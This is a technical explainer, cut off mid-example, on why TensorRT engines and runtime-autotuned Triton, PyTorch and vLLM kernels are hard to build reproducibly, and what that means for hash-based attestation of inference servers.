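# Reproducibility of compiled inference artifacts: TensorRT engines, autotuned kernels and their reference values

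## Attestation, reference values and compiled inference code

Inference means running a trained machine-learning model on an input to compute an output. The model consists of weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and a computation graph, which lists the operations that combine those weights with the input. A graphics processor (GPU) can't run either directly, so before deployment a compiler such as NVIDIA's TensorRT usually turns the model into kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU, and a plan for the order in which to run them.

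A customer may want proof of which code a machine runs before sending it medical records, and an auditor may want to confirm that a company serves the model it claims to serve. The standard method is to compare a cryptographic hash of the running software with the hash they expect. This is difficult for compiled inference code because two compilations of the same model on the same machine can produce different files, in which case nobody can know the right hash in advance.

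### From a trained model to machine code

A developer who wants to serve a trained image classifier with TensorRT usually starts with an `.onnx` file. ONNX is an interchange format for trained models and, according to NVIDIA, TensorRT's primary means of importing them. The file contains the computation graph, and the weights are stored either in the same file or alongside it.

NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a build phase and a runtime phase. In the build phase, the TensorRT builder reads the model, times the available kernels for each layer on the target GPU and selects the fastest. It writes the result to a file that NVIDIA calls an engine or a plan. The engine holds the model graph, the compiled kernels, pointers to any add-on code and almost all of the weights. In the runtime phase, a library loads the engine and executes it on the GPU.

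Programmers write kernels in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's dialect of C++ for GPUs, and save them in `.cu` files. NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, separates the GPU code from the CPU code. According to NVIDIA's *NVCC* (2025), the compiler translates the GPU code into PTX, an assembly language for a virtual GPU that exists only as a specification. Another tool, ptxas, then translates the PTX into a cubin, which is machine code for one real architecture. Developers can pack several cubins and several versions of PTX into a fatbin, a container inside an ordinary program or library.

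| Stage | Typical file | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exported model | `.onnx` | Computation graph and weights |
| Kernel source | `.cu` | CUDA C++ |
| Intermediate code | `.ptx` | Assembly for a virtual GPU |
| Machine code | `.cubin` | Finished code for one GPU architecture |
| Container | `.fatbin` | Cubins and PTX for several architectures |
| Compiled model | engine, or plan | Chosen kernels, execution plan, most of the weights |

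Machine code is not very portable between GPUs. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* gives the example of a cubin for compute capability 8.6 (NVIDIA's version number for a GPU's features), which runs on GPUs of version 8.6 or 8.9 but will not load on 8.0 or 9.0. PTX is more portable because the GPU driver can compile it for a newer GPU while the program runs.

A TensorRT engine is a program, not just model data in a different format. NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted native code on both the GPU and the host computer, and that the file format has no sandbox. An outsider who checks the operating system and the serving software but not the engine therefore leaves part of the running code unchecked.

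### Hashes, attestation and reference values

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. A measurement is a hash of software or data that a machine records to report later.

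*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the parties to attestation. The attester is the machine being examined, and it produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. A verifier appraises the evidence. A relying party, such as a customer deciding whether to send data, acts on the verifier's result. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

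The part of the machine that measures software must be isolated from that software, because otherwise malicious software could report a harmless hash. A trusted execution environment (TEE), often a whole virtual machine, can provide this isolation. The hardware separates the TEE from the rest of the computer and signs reports about its contents with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Measurement commonly proceeds in layers. The firmware measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can then measure the application.

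Suppose the verifier is a clinic that will send scans to a rented server only if the server runs version 4 of a particular program. The clinic sends a random number, and the server returns a signed report containing that number and a hash that begins with `7c1e`. The clinic can tell from the signature that genuine hardware made the report, and from the random number that the report is not a replay of an old one. But it can't yet tell whether the hash belongs to version 4 or to an altered version that copies every scan to a third party. To tell them apart, the clinic must already know the expected hash of version 4, which is called the reference value.

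Other documents use the terms "known-good values" or "golden measurements". Birkholz and colleagues prefer the broader term "reference values" because a policy can accept any value in a range or set, as well as require an exact match. Ranges work for version numbers but not for hashes, because similar files don't have similar hashes. One harmless substitution in an engine changes its hash as unpredictably as malicious code would. To check a compiled file, the verifier therefore needs either the exact hash or a list of acceptable ones.

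### Reproducible builds

The simplest source of a reference value is the vendor, who compiles the program and publishes its hash. Malte Poll and Paul Meyer explain the weakness of this approach in their slides for *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM. Any vendor whose hashes the verifier accepts can mount an attack by supplying the reference value of a malicious binary. The comparison succeeds, but it shows only that the binary came from the vendor. Poll and Meyer want the reference value to be a function of the source code, which they write as `referenceValues = f(sourceCode)`.

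A reproducible build yields byte-identical output whenever someone repeats it from the same inputs, including the same versions of the compilers, linkers and libraries that make up the toolchain. An outsider can therefore download the source, run the specified toolchain, hash the output and compare. The vendor may still publish a hash for convenience, but the first independent rebuild would expose a false one.

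The LLVM Project's *Deterministic builds with clang and lld* describes several levels of build determinism. The lowest requires identical output only from the same source in the same directory on the same machine. Higher levels also require that the output not depend on partial rebuilds or the directory's name. At the highest level, "universal determinism", everybody who follows the build instructions gets the same bits, whatever machine they use. The lower levels are enough for developers who only want to avoid recompiling unchanged files, but a remote verifier needs the highest, or at least a precise description of a build environment that it can recreate.

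Ordinary software often fails to reproduce at first, mostly for mundane reasons. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes a project at Meta to make the Linux kernel reproducible. (This kernel is the core of an operating system, not a GPU kernel.) A standard build embeds the time, the user and machine names, a version string and a newly generated archive of header files. It can also sign modules with a key generated for that build alone. Lilly hashed every object file after each of two builds, compared the hashes, traced each mismatch to its cause and repeated the process. Eventually all of the about 4,800 object files matched, as did the finished images.

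The result is a proof of concept on the public version of Linux, without the patches in Meta's production kernels, and it required disabling module signing and some other features. Most of the items that differed between builds were labels. A timestamp, for example, doesn't affect what the program does and is easy to set to a constant. Lilly wanted reproducible builds because without them an attestation degrades "from a proof into a promise".

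GPU code can also differ between compilations of the same source. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user compiled a source file that only defines one constant. Two runs of nvcc from CUDA 12.6 produced object files whose SHA-256 hashes began `1427f8aa` and `b9638413`. The user traced the difference to a compiler-generated symbol name, which contained the number 37308 after one compilation and 37378 after another. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the nvcc option `--frandom-seed` replaces the random numbers in generated names with a user-supplied value, so that repeated compilations can produce identical PTX and object files.

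### Why an engine resists this treatment

TensorRT can choose different kernels each time it builds an engine, so removing timestamps is not enough to make builds reproducible. It chooses kernels by timing the candidates, and other work on the GPU and changes in GPU clock speed make those timings noisy. When two candidates are almost equally fast, the noise can determine which one goes into the engine. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* warns that repeated builds typically will not produce engines that return bit-identical results.

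In *Trtexec generates different engines when using the same platform/machine*, a 2022 forum post, a user reported getting a different engine every time from one ONNX file on one computer with a single GPU, and different results from calculations that used those engines. The post concerns an old version, TensorRT 7.1.3, but NVIDIA's current documentation describes the same mechanism. According to an older reply in another forum thread, *TensorRT ICudaEngine serialization size is different for the same uff file INetworkDefinition*, repeated builds normally produce different engine files because system load and available memory can affect the choice of implementations, but it would be unexpected for repeated saves of the same engine to produce different files.

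An auditor can rebuild the Linux kernel on a laptop, but rebuilding a TensorRT engine requires a GPU on which to time the candidate kernels. By default, NVIDIA guarantees compatibility only with the GPU model, operating system, processor architecture and TensorRT version used to build the engine. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* describes a mode that produces engines for all GPUs from the Ampere generation onward, by excluding kernels that rely on architecture-specific instructions or need more memory than some of the devices have. TensorRT 11.5.0 extended this mode to Linux servers with Arm processors. An auditor with a different GPU could then run the operator's engine, but would have little reason to expect a rebuild to produce the same file, because the kernels would be timed on different hardware.

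Listing every acceptable hash is also impractical. Suppose a model has 40 layers, each with two candidate kernels of nearly equal speed. If noise settled each choice independently, there would be 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible engines, all legitimate. Real engines will not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why a verifier cannot build every variant in advance and collect the hashes.

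### Three senses of "the same"

When an engineer claims that two builds of a model are the same, the claim may be about the bytes in the artifact, the kernels chosen, or the numerical outputs for a given input. A hash comparison shows only whether the bytes agree. Customers usually care about the outputs, while security reviewers care about which code runs. Each step from one kind of sameness to another needs its own argument.

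Different kernels can give different outputs even when all of them are correct, because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. For values between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, a range that includes 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers lie 2³ = 8 apart. Now add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in two ways:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

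In the second line, the exact value inside the brackets is −99,999,999, which the format cannot represent. The nearest values it can represent are −100,000,000 and −99,999,992, so the computer rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that moving the brackets can change the result.

This matters for inference because a matrix multiplication computes many sums of products, and kernels differ in how they divide up those sums. In a white paper on floating-point arithmetic, NVIDIA computes the dot product of two four-element vectors in three ways: by keeping a running total, by adding in pairs and then adding the results, and by using a fused instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding step instead of two. All three methods follow the IEEE 754 standard, but their results can differ. For one set of inputs, a fused multiply-and-add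 gives 2⁻⁴⁶, while separate operations give exactly 0. These differences come from the choice of method, not from faulty hardware. According to NVIDIA, the running-total method gives exactly the same result on any system that follows the standard.

These examples are extreme, and NVIDIA says that kernel choice usually has a very small effect on a model's final result. But any difference, however small, causes a comparison of hashes or exact bits to fail.

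Equal outputs do not prove that the same kernel ran. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a summation routine with a setting that guarantees bit-for-bit identical results on different GPUs, even when their architectures require different machine code. With this setting, the routine groups its inputs by size into a fixed number of ranges and accumulates them in a fixed structure, which adds 20 to 30 percent to the running time for large problems. Some inputs give identical results even without this guarantee. NVIDIA's sample program adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the loosest setting, which does not guarantee a fixed order, and checks that the answer is exactly 6. Whole numbers this small add without rounding, so every order gives the same sum, and a test with such inputs would never reveal that somebody had swapped the kernel.

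Identical bytes can also result in different machine code on the GPU. One fatbin can supply different cubins to different GPUs. If it supplies PTX, the driver does the final translation, and NVIDIA notes that a driver upgrade discards the stored translations so that programs can benefit from the new compiler. Unchanged source can also produce different hashes, as it did for the forum user's constant. Two engines can contain exactly the same kernels but different weights, which makes them different models.

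Even an identical binary can give different numbers from run to run, according to OpenXLA, the project behind the XLA compiler for machine learning. Thousands of GPU threads may add to one memory location in whatever order they finish, and the order affects the rounding. By contrast, NVIDIA says that a finished TensorRT engine returns the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, except for layers that draw random numbers and certain layers that write several values to one position. But servers usually process inputs in batches, and the output for an input can change with its position in the batch or with the other inputs in the batch. A verifier can therefore use a matching engine hash to predict the exact output only if they also know the runtime environment and the make-up of the batch.

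## How TensorRT chooses kernels by timing them

A model specifies what an engine must calculate but mostly leaves open how, and TensorRT's builder fills in the rest by timing candidate kernels.

### The steps of a build

TensorRT first parses the model into a network of layers, which are operations such as convolutions or matrix multiplications. The builder removes layers that don't affect the output, then looks for groups of layers that a single kernel can handle. NVIDIA calls this fusion. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, fusion avoids launching a separate kernel for each layer, which takes on the order of microseconds per launch, and avoids writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory.

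For example, one fused layer in ResNet, a family of image classifiers, is named `res2a_branch1 + res2a + res2a_relu`. The plus signs join the names of the three original layers: a convolution, an addition that brings in another branch's output, and an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

For each remaining layer, the builder lists the available tactics, TensorRT's word for candidate implementations. Two tactics for the same convolution may split the work into blocks of different sizes or expect the data in a different order in memory. Some tactics need scratch memory, and the builder skips any that need more than the developer allows. Developers can raise the optimization level from its default of 3 to make the builder search longer for fast tactics. The selection can also change with the batch size and other input dimensions that developers ask the builder to optimize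 for.

The builder then runs each tactic at least four times by default and averages the times. For common layer types, if a layer has the same parameters and the same input and output configuration as an earlier one, the builder reuses the earlier timings.

TensorRT usually chooses the fastest tactic for each layer, but it tries to minimize the running time of the whole engine. Tactics for neighbouring layers may need their data in different layouts, and if converting the data takes longer than a fast tactic saves, a slower tactic is the better choice. A change of tactic in one layer can therefore change the best choice in the next.

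Finally, the builder serializes the result, or writes it to the engine file. The file contains the model graph, the kernels, the weights, the exact TensorRT version and the compute capability of the GPU. The weights can differ from those in the `.onnx` file because TensorRT can merge a convolution with batch normalization, a rescaling step that often follows it, and store the merged weights. An auditor therefore can't always confirm which model is inside by searching the engine for the original bytes.

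Some engines hold few or no weights. NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* describes an option that strips most weights from the engine file. The application must then supply them from the original model when it first loads the engine. Another option lets an application replace the weights of a finished engine without rebuilding it. In both cases, the hash of the engine file does not identify the weights the GPU uses.

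### Where timing noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from the GPU's clock. A GPU normally idles at a low clock speed and takes time to speed up when work arrives. If the builder times one tactic before the clock has sped up and another after, the first looks slower than it is. Other programs also interfere by competing for the GPU's processors, caches and memory bandwidth. NVIDIA warns that two builders on one GPU disturb each other's timings, although builders on separate GPUs do not. Compiling several models at once on a shared GPU therefore makes the builds harder to repeat.

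Operators may also have a good reason to limit the GPU during a build, since the kernels that are fastest on an idle GPU may not be fastest on a server where several inferences share it. NVIDIA therefore suggests limiting the builder to part of the GPU, and gives 50 percent as an example. This limit is an input to the build, just as the model is, so an auditor who repeated the build with the whole GPU could get different kernels even if nobody had tampered with anything.

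Noise changes the result only when two tactics are close. Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, in *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, recorded such a case for the fused ResNet layer described above. They listed the timings of seven candidate kernels in each of two builds. Two of the kernels have names that are identical except for one word, which is "interior" in one and "medium" in the other:

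| Kernel | First build | Second build |
|---|---|---|
| "interior" | 43.2 µs (chosen) | 42.7 µs |
| "medium" | 48.0 µs | 42.6 µs (chosen) |

The paper gives these values in microseconds (0.0432, for example), but a GPU kernel can't plausibly finish that quickly, so the table here assumes milliseconds. In the second build, TensorRT chose "medium" by a margin of 0.1 µs, far less than the 5.4 µs change in that kernel's timing between the two builds.

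### How often near-ties flip

Small chances of a flip add up quickly. Suppose, for example, that one tactic is truly 0.5 µs faster than another and that each timing run adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 µs. The builder runs each tactic n times and compares the averages.

An average of n runs has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). The slower tactic wins if noise shifts this difference by more than 0.5 µs in its favour. The probability is

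p = Φ(−0.5 / √(2/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Two builds agree on the layer if both choose the faster tactic or both choose the slower one, which happens with probability (1 − p)² + p². For 50 such layers with independent noise, the probability of complete agreement is that number to the power of 50.

| Runs per tactic (n) | Slower tactic wins | Two builds agree on one layer | Two builds agree on all 50 |
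|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 64% | about 1 in 7 billion |
| 8 | 16% | 73% | about 1 in 5.5 million |
| 64 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 79% |

More runs make agreement much more likely, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. For a 99 percent chance of agreement on all 50 layers, the builder would need about 111 runs per tactic if the gap were 0.5 µs and about 11,000 if it were 0.05 µs. If two tactics were exactly tied, each would have an even chance of being chosen however many runs the builder made.

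The example overstates how often two builds would differ. Real networks often repeat the same layer, and the builder reuses timings for identical layers, so 50 layers may involve far fewer than 50 separate decisions. With five decisions, two builds would agree about 10 percent of the time at n = 4. Many layers probably also have one kernel that is clearly the fastest.

It is too optimistic in another respect, because real noise isn't independent from run to run. A low clock speed or a competing program can affect all the runs of one tactic, and averaging them won't remove the shared error. In a forum post about TensorRT 8.0.1, *TensorRT engines are built so differently with the same IBuilderConfig*, a user raised both the minimum and the average number of timing iterations, hoping that repeated builds would converge, but the engines' speeds still varied. The post doesn't establish why, but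 possible reasons include shared noise and tactics with nearly equal speeds.

### Measured differences between builds

In *Demystifying TensorRT* (2021), Shafi, Rai and colleagues measured how these flips change a model's answers. They built three engines from each model on each of two small NVIDIA computers for embedded use, the Jetson Xavier NX and the more powerful Jetson Xavier AGX. They gave all the engines the same images and counted how often two engines chose different labels. The engines disagreed on 0.1 to 0.8 percent of 60,000 predictions.

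One particular convolution kernel ran nine, eight and six times respectively in three engines built from the image classifier Inception-v4 on the same board. The engines therefore differed in their executable content, not just in any timestamps or labels in the file.

At the time, TensorRT could choose the numerical precision as well as the kernels, and these engines used 16-bit numbers, so reduced precision could have caused the disagreements. Shafi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 32-bit engines in the later *Repercussions* paper. The table shows the number of disagreements between engines 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3.

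| Model and board | 16-bit engines | 32-bit engines |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, NX | 105, 105, 0 | 87, 85, 89 |
| ResNet-18, AGX | 243, 224, 183 | 151, 119, 95 |
| VGG-16, AGX | 269, 0, 269 | 223, 223, 0 |
| Inception, AGX | 461, 296, 497 | 275, 161, 347 |

The 16-bit counts are the same in both papers, so only the 32-bit counts are new evidence. They show that engines still disagree at full precision. Two of the 16-bit VGG-16 engines gave identical labels on every image, while the third disagreed with each of them on 269 images. This is what one would expect if two builds sometimes resolve a few near-ties the same way and sometimes don't.

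When the researchers made TensorRT reuse the kernel choices from an earlier build, all the disagreements disappeared, which is good evidence that the choice of kernels caused them. The underlying numerical differences were small. For ResNet-18, the probabilities that two engines gave for the disputed labels differed by about 0.001 to 0.007, enough to swap the top two labels when their probabilities were nearly equal. The researchers also compared the engines' top five labels for three models and found no mismatches.

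The disagreement rates could be quite different in other settings, such as for a large language model on a current server GPU. The models were small image networks, and both boards used NVIDIA's older Volta architecture. The total of 60,000 also matches the size of the 2021 study's set of deliberately distorted images, so the rates may come from those images, on which classifiers make many more errors and are probably less certain.

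The papers' speed measurements are harder to interpret. The 2021 study reported that some models ran more slowly on the more powerful AGX than on the NX, including ResNet-18, which took 13.95 ms on the AGX and 12.65 ms on the NX. But in a separate comparison of three ResNet-18 engines built on the AGX, one took 13.94 ms and the other two took 9.15 and 9.02 ms. With either of the faster engines, ResNet-18 would have run faster on the AGX than on the NX. In the later paper, nine of ten models ran slower on the second engine than on the first, and slower still on the third. Random kernel choices would hardly ever produce such a regular pattern, so heat, test order or the way the researchers arranged the results may have contributed.

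Users still run into the problem on more recent versions. One user of TensorRT 10.8 on NVIDIA's Thor-U chip ran the same build command several times and got two different engine graphs, which gave different inference results.

### Version 11.0 takes precision out of the builder's hands

Until version 11.0, the builder could also vary the precision of the arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*, a developer could set a flag that permitted 16-bit floating-point or 8-bit integer arithmetic, and TensorRT would then consider lower-precision kernels automatically. A 16-bit kernel and a 32-bit one could in principle take almost the same time, so the builder might choose different ones in different builds. Switching between them can change the output far more than changing the order of additions, because a 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits,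 compared with 24 for a 32-bit one.

The engine sizes in the 2021 study may be an example. The original ResNet-18 model took up 44.65 MB. Its engine was 22.5 MB on the NX, about half as large, but 52.49 MB on the AGX. These sizes would be consistent with the builder choosing 16-bit weights on the NX and mostly 32-bit weights on the AGX.

Since version 11.0, TensorRT has accepted only strongly typed networks, in which the model specifies the precision of every tensor (an array of numbers passed between layers) and the builder must follow it. This moves the choice of precision out of the timing process and into the model file, where an auditor can hash and read it.

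NVIDIA says the builder still tunes over different data layouts to find the best set of kernels. The 32-bit experiments above suggest that builds can still differ, since those engines produced different results even without reduced precision.

With the TF32 flag on, the precision of a 32-bit layer can also depend on which kernel the builder selects. Kernels for these layers may use Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units, in a mode that rounds the inputs to 11 significant binary digits before multiplying. NVIDIA notes that the builder sometimes selects a kernel without Tensor Cores even when one with them is available.

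### What ties an engine to its machine

The fastest kernel on one GPU may be slower than the alternatives on another, or may not run there at all. By default, an engine is restricted to the GPU model, system and TensorRT version used to build it. *Advanced Topics*, which covers version 10, describes how TensorRT enforces part of this restriction. The engine fails to load if the library version or compute capability doesn't match the record in the file. If the cache size, memory bus width or number of processors differs, TensorRT only issues a warning.

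An engine will often run on a GPU it wasn't tuned for. NVIDIA suggests this for developers who can't build for every card, and gives the example of an engine built on an RTX 4080 running on an RTX 4090, usually with only a small loss of speed. A successful load therefore gives a verifier only weak evidence about which GPU the operator built the engine on.

Developers can relax the restrictions when they build:

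| Build setting | Where the engine can run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The same GPU model and TensorRT version | None |
| Version compatibility | Supported later versions of TensorRT | The engine may be slower and by default carries a copy of a small runtime library |
| Same compute capability | Other GPUs with the same compute capability | The engine may be slower than an unrestricted one |
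| Ampere and later | All GPUs from the Ampere generation onward | The builder excludes more tactics, and the engine is generally slower than with the previous setting |

NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists only two combinations in which version compatibility works across major versions: version 10 engines on a version 11 runtime, and version 8 engines on a version 10 runtime. The smaller runtime library, called the lean runtime, also lacks some operator implementations, so the builder has fewer to choose from. According to NVIDIA, engines are not portable between platforms such as Linux and Windows, and none of the settings changes this.

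These modes let one file serve many machines, so a verifier has only one hash to check. They don't make the build repeatable, because the builder still times the remaining tactics.

TensorRT can reject an engine even when it was built on the same type of machine. In *Tensor-RT rejects engine cache pre-built on same device type*, a user describes a fleet of Jetson AGX Orin computers. The team compiled engines on one of them and copied the files to the others, but TensorRT often rejected some of the files and recompiled the models on the device. The log warned against using an engine across different device models, although the boards were nominally identical. NVIDIA does not support its hardware compatibility modes on JetPack, the standard software for Jetson boards. The automatic rebuild keeps the service running, but it replaces a file whose hash is known with a new one whose hash is not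 known in advance.

### How repeatable a finished engine is

The builder times kernels only while it is building an engine. Once the engine is built, NVIDIA guarantees repeatable outputs, with documented exceptions, and asks users to report any other variation as a bug.

Layers that fill a tensor with random numbers are an exception. TensorRT stores the random-number generator's state in the execution context, the object that holds an engine's working data. It updates that state after each call, so a second call with the same input draws different numbers.

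Scatter layers write values to listed positions in a tensor. In the modes that NVIDIA identifies, if the same position is listed twice, TensorRT arbitrarily keeps one of the competing values. For example, if a layer writes both 3 and 7 to position 5, the output may contain either number, a difference too large to come from rounding.

For a busy server, the most important exception is batching. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 10.12.0 Release Notes* report that the language model BERT, running in 16-bit precision, could give different outputs at different batch sizes on H20 and RTX 5080 GPUs. Developers can reduce this kind of variation with a build setting called distributive independence. It guarantees that a layer behaves as if it used identical operations for every item along certain axes of a tensor, such as the items in a batch. Identical inputs in one batch then give identical outputs. With this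 setting, the engine cannot hold several profiles, each tuned for a different range of input sizes, and it may run more slowly.

The guarantee also does not hold across GPU types. In *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, daniel.widmann asked whether recording the tactics from one build and reusing them on a different GPU would give the same results. The reply was that the same tactic can give slightly different outputs on GPUs with different architectures, and a set of tactics valid on one GPU may not be valid on another.

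## Kernels compiled and tuned at run time

TensorRT writes its engine file before the model goes into service, so an operator can at least hash the file and give the hash to an auditor. Much of the software that serves large language models produces no such file. It ships with some kernels as source code and uses just-in-time (JIT) compilation to build them on the serving machine, either at start-up or when a request first needs them.

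### From a Python function to a cubin

Triton is a programming language for GPU kernels, unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name. A programmer writes a kernel as a Python function and marks it with a decorator. Triton compiles the function when a program first calls it, by which time the argument types and the target GPU are known.

According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025), Triton compiles the function for an NVIDIA GPU by translating it first into its own intermediate code, then into a second form adapted to GPUs, the intermediate code of the LLVM compiler project, PTX, and finally a cubin. Triton keeps a file from every stage in a kernel cache, by default in `~/.triton/cache/`, so that the next run can skip the work.

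Triton finds cached kernels by a key, which it computes roughly as follows:

key = SHA-256(Triton installation, source, backend, options, environment variables)

The first part covers the Triton version and hashes of the core compiler files. The source part covers the kernel's code, name, argument types and any values fixed at compile time. The backend part identifies the GPU platform and architecture. The options include the number of warps, which are groups of threads that execute together. The last part covers only the environment variables that Triton's developers have listed as affecting compilation.

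If a programmer changes one line of a kernel but keeps its name, the cache key changes and Triton compiles the kernel again. The old entry stays in the cache, unused. Moving to a GPU with a different architecture also changes the key.

The cache key is a hash of the compiler's inputs, not of the resulting cubin. Two servers with the same key compiled from the same listed inputs, but Triton doesn't compare their cubins. According to Red Hat, if `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` is 1, Triton first looks in a separate folder for a replacement kernel, which a developer may have edited by hand. If it finds one, it skips the cache. A verifier who relies on cache keys therefore also needs to know that this setting was off.

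### Timing configurations for each input shape

A Triton programmer can leave some of a kernel's settings to be chosen by timing the alternatives. The `triton.autotune` decorator takes a list of configurations and a list of argument names. In an example from Triton's documentation, one configuration processes blocks of 128 elements with 4 warps, and the other processes blocks of 1,024 elements with 8 warps. The named argument is `x_size`, the length of the input. Whenever `x_size` takes a new value, Triton runs the kernel with both configurations and keeps the faster one.

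Like TensorRT's tactic selection, this process compares candidates by timing them and is just as sensitive to noise, but it happens while the program is running. The choice can affect the output as well as the speed. Suppose the kernel adds 4,096 numbers. With blocks of 128, it computes 32 partial sums and then combines them, while with blocks of 1,024 it computes only four. The results can differ because the numbers are added in a different order, which can change the rounding.

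By default, Triton saves the compiled code to disk but not the timings, so each restart repeats the timing runs. The block size is a value fixed at compile time and the number of warps is a compiler option, so each configuration has its own key and entry in the kernel cache. An auditor who copied the cache from a server would find a cubin for each configuration, but couldn't tell from their presence which one the server had been using. An operator can make Triton print the configuration it selected by setting `TRITON_PRINT_AUTOTUNING` to 1.

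The developer can also supply a function that discards unpromising configurations before timing starts. That function is part of the build too, since it limits which kernels can be selected.

### Tuning in PyTorch and XLA

Many developers use Triton without writing Triton code themselves. They use `torch.compile`, the compiler in PyTorch, which is the most widely used library for building neural networks. The compiler's Dynamo component records the operations that a model's Python code performs, and its Inductor component generates kernels for them, many in Triton.

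Inductor can time alternatives of its own. vLLM's *torch.compile integration*, part of the documentation of a popular open-source server for language models, reproduces the log of one such contest. The task was to multiply an 8 × 2,048 matrix by a 2,048 × 3,072 matrix. These are four of the ten candidates:

| Candidate | Time | Output columns per block | Steps along the summed dimension | Warps |
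|---|---|---|---|---|
| `triton_mm_4` | 13.0 µs (chosen) | 32 | 128 | 2 |
| `triton_mm_8` | 13.4 µs | 64 | 128 | 4 |
| `triton_mm_12` | 14.8 µs | 128 | 128 | 4 |
| `mm` (NVIDIA's cuBLAS library) | 16.0 µs | – | – | – |

The first two are only 0.4 µs apart, so a small disturbance could reverse their order. They divide the output matrix differently, but both work through the 2,048 products behind each output number in steps of 128. They may therefore add those products in the same order and return identical bits, even though their machine code differs. Switching to the cuBLAS kernel, or to one of the candidates that use steps of 32 or 64, would be more likely to change the rounding.

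vLLM leaves this tuning off by default because it can take from seconds to minutes. It compiles one general version of each part of the model that works for any batch size. An operator who wants more speed can list particular batch sizes, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and vLLM then compiles and tunes a version for each. The operator's list is therefore another input to the build.

XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX library, also generates some GPU kernels in Triton and tunes their parameters. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describes an optional folder where XLA stores one file of tuning results for each distinct group of fused operations. On later runs, XLA reuses the stored results and tunes only new groups.

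XLA's saved files hold only autotuning choices, whereas Triton's kernel cache holds compiled code. XLA still has to run the other compilation steps, so a different compiler version could turn the same choices into different kernels. Users have to check the version themselves, and OpenXLA suggests keeping a separate folder for each version. Reusing saved choices is one of the main ways to make builds repeatable, but an operator has to turn it on.

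### What a server compiles, and when

When vLLM starts, it traces the model's main function and splits the recorded operations into pieces at each attention operation (the step in which a language model relates each token, or fragment of text, to the earlier ones). In vLLM's example, a small Llama model gives 17 pieces, of which only three are distinct: the part before the first attention operation, the part between two consecutive ones, and the part after the last. Inductor compiles these three, and vLLM saves the results.

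vLLM chooses the cache folder by hashing its own settings, PyTorch's settings and the source files that it traced. A change to any of those files leads to a new folder and a new compilation. Operators can copy the folder to other machines with the same environment, which vLLM recommends for services that often start new instances.

The attention kernels and some others stay outside the compiled pieces, and vLLM prepares them in a warm-up phase. It runs two artificial batches through the model, one imitating prompt reading and one imitating token generation, so that Triton compiles the kernels involved. On GPUs of compute capability 9.0 or higher, it also tunes FlashInfer, a library that offers several implementations of the same operation. According to vLLM, FlashInfer benchmarks each implementation and stores the results, and without this tuning it chooses by fixed rules, which may make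 the operation much slower.

FlashInfer can run the CUDA C++ toolchain on the serving machine. In the forum thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a user's log shows a vLLM process trying to compile a `.cu` file from FlashInfer into the user's cache folder and failing because the machine lacked a CUDA header file. A server like this needs a working compiler, and its header files are inputs to the kernels it compiles.

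vLLM guarantees that all compilation finishes before it serves any requests. That guarantee seems to cover `torch.compile` but not every kernel. In May 2026 vLLM's developers merged a fix for kernels used by Mamba2, a type of language-model layer that works without attention. As tdoublep (2026), in *[Hybrid] Warmup Mamba2 SSD kernel*, explained, Triton had been tuning those kernels during the first real request, which caused a long delay. The fix moved the tuning to start-up.

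The same month, the developers merged a monitor for such events. arpera (2026), in *[Feature] Add Triton kernel JIT compilation monitor for inference*, proposed it because developers had found recent cases only after long investigations. After warm-up, the monitor logs a warning whenever Triton compiles or tunes a kernel. This usually happens because a request had an unexpected shape or the cache lacked an entry. vLLM's current version also watches two other kernel languages, CuTeDSL and TileLang, and an operator can turn the warnings into errors.

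The monitor is meant to find delays and would be a weak security control. Its Triton hook runs after compilation, so in error mode the new kernel already exists when the error appears, though the error should stop the request from using it. The monitor also does not track FlashInfer's use of the CUDA compiler or compilation inside the GPU driver.

### Code missing from the launch measurement

In the earlier example, a clinic checks a rented server before sending scans. The server boots at 9:00, and the hardware signs a measurement of the firmware, operating system and disk image. The image contains vLLM, PyTorch, Triton and the kernels' source code. vLLM starts compiling and tuning at 9:02 and begins serving requests at 9:05. At 11:30, a request with an unusual shape causes Triton to compile one more kernel.

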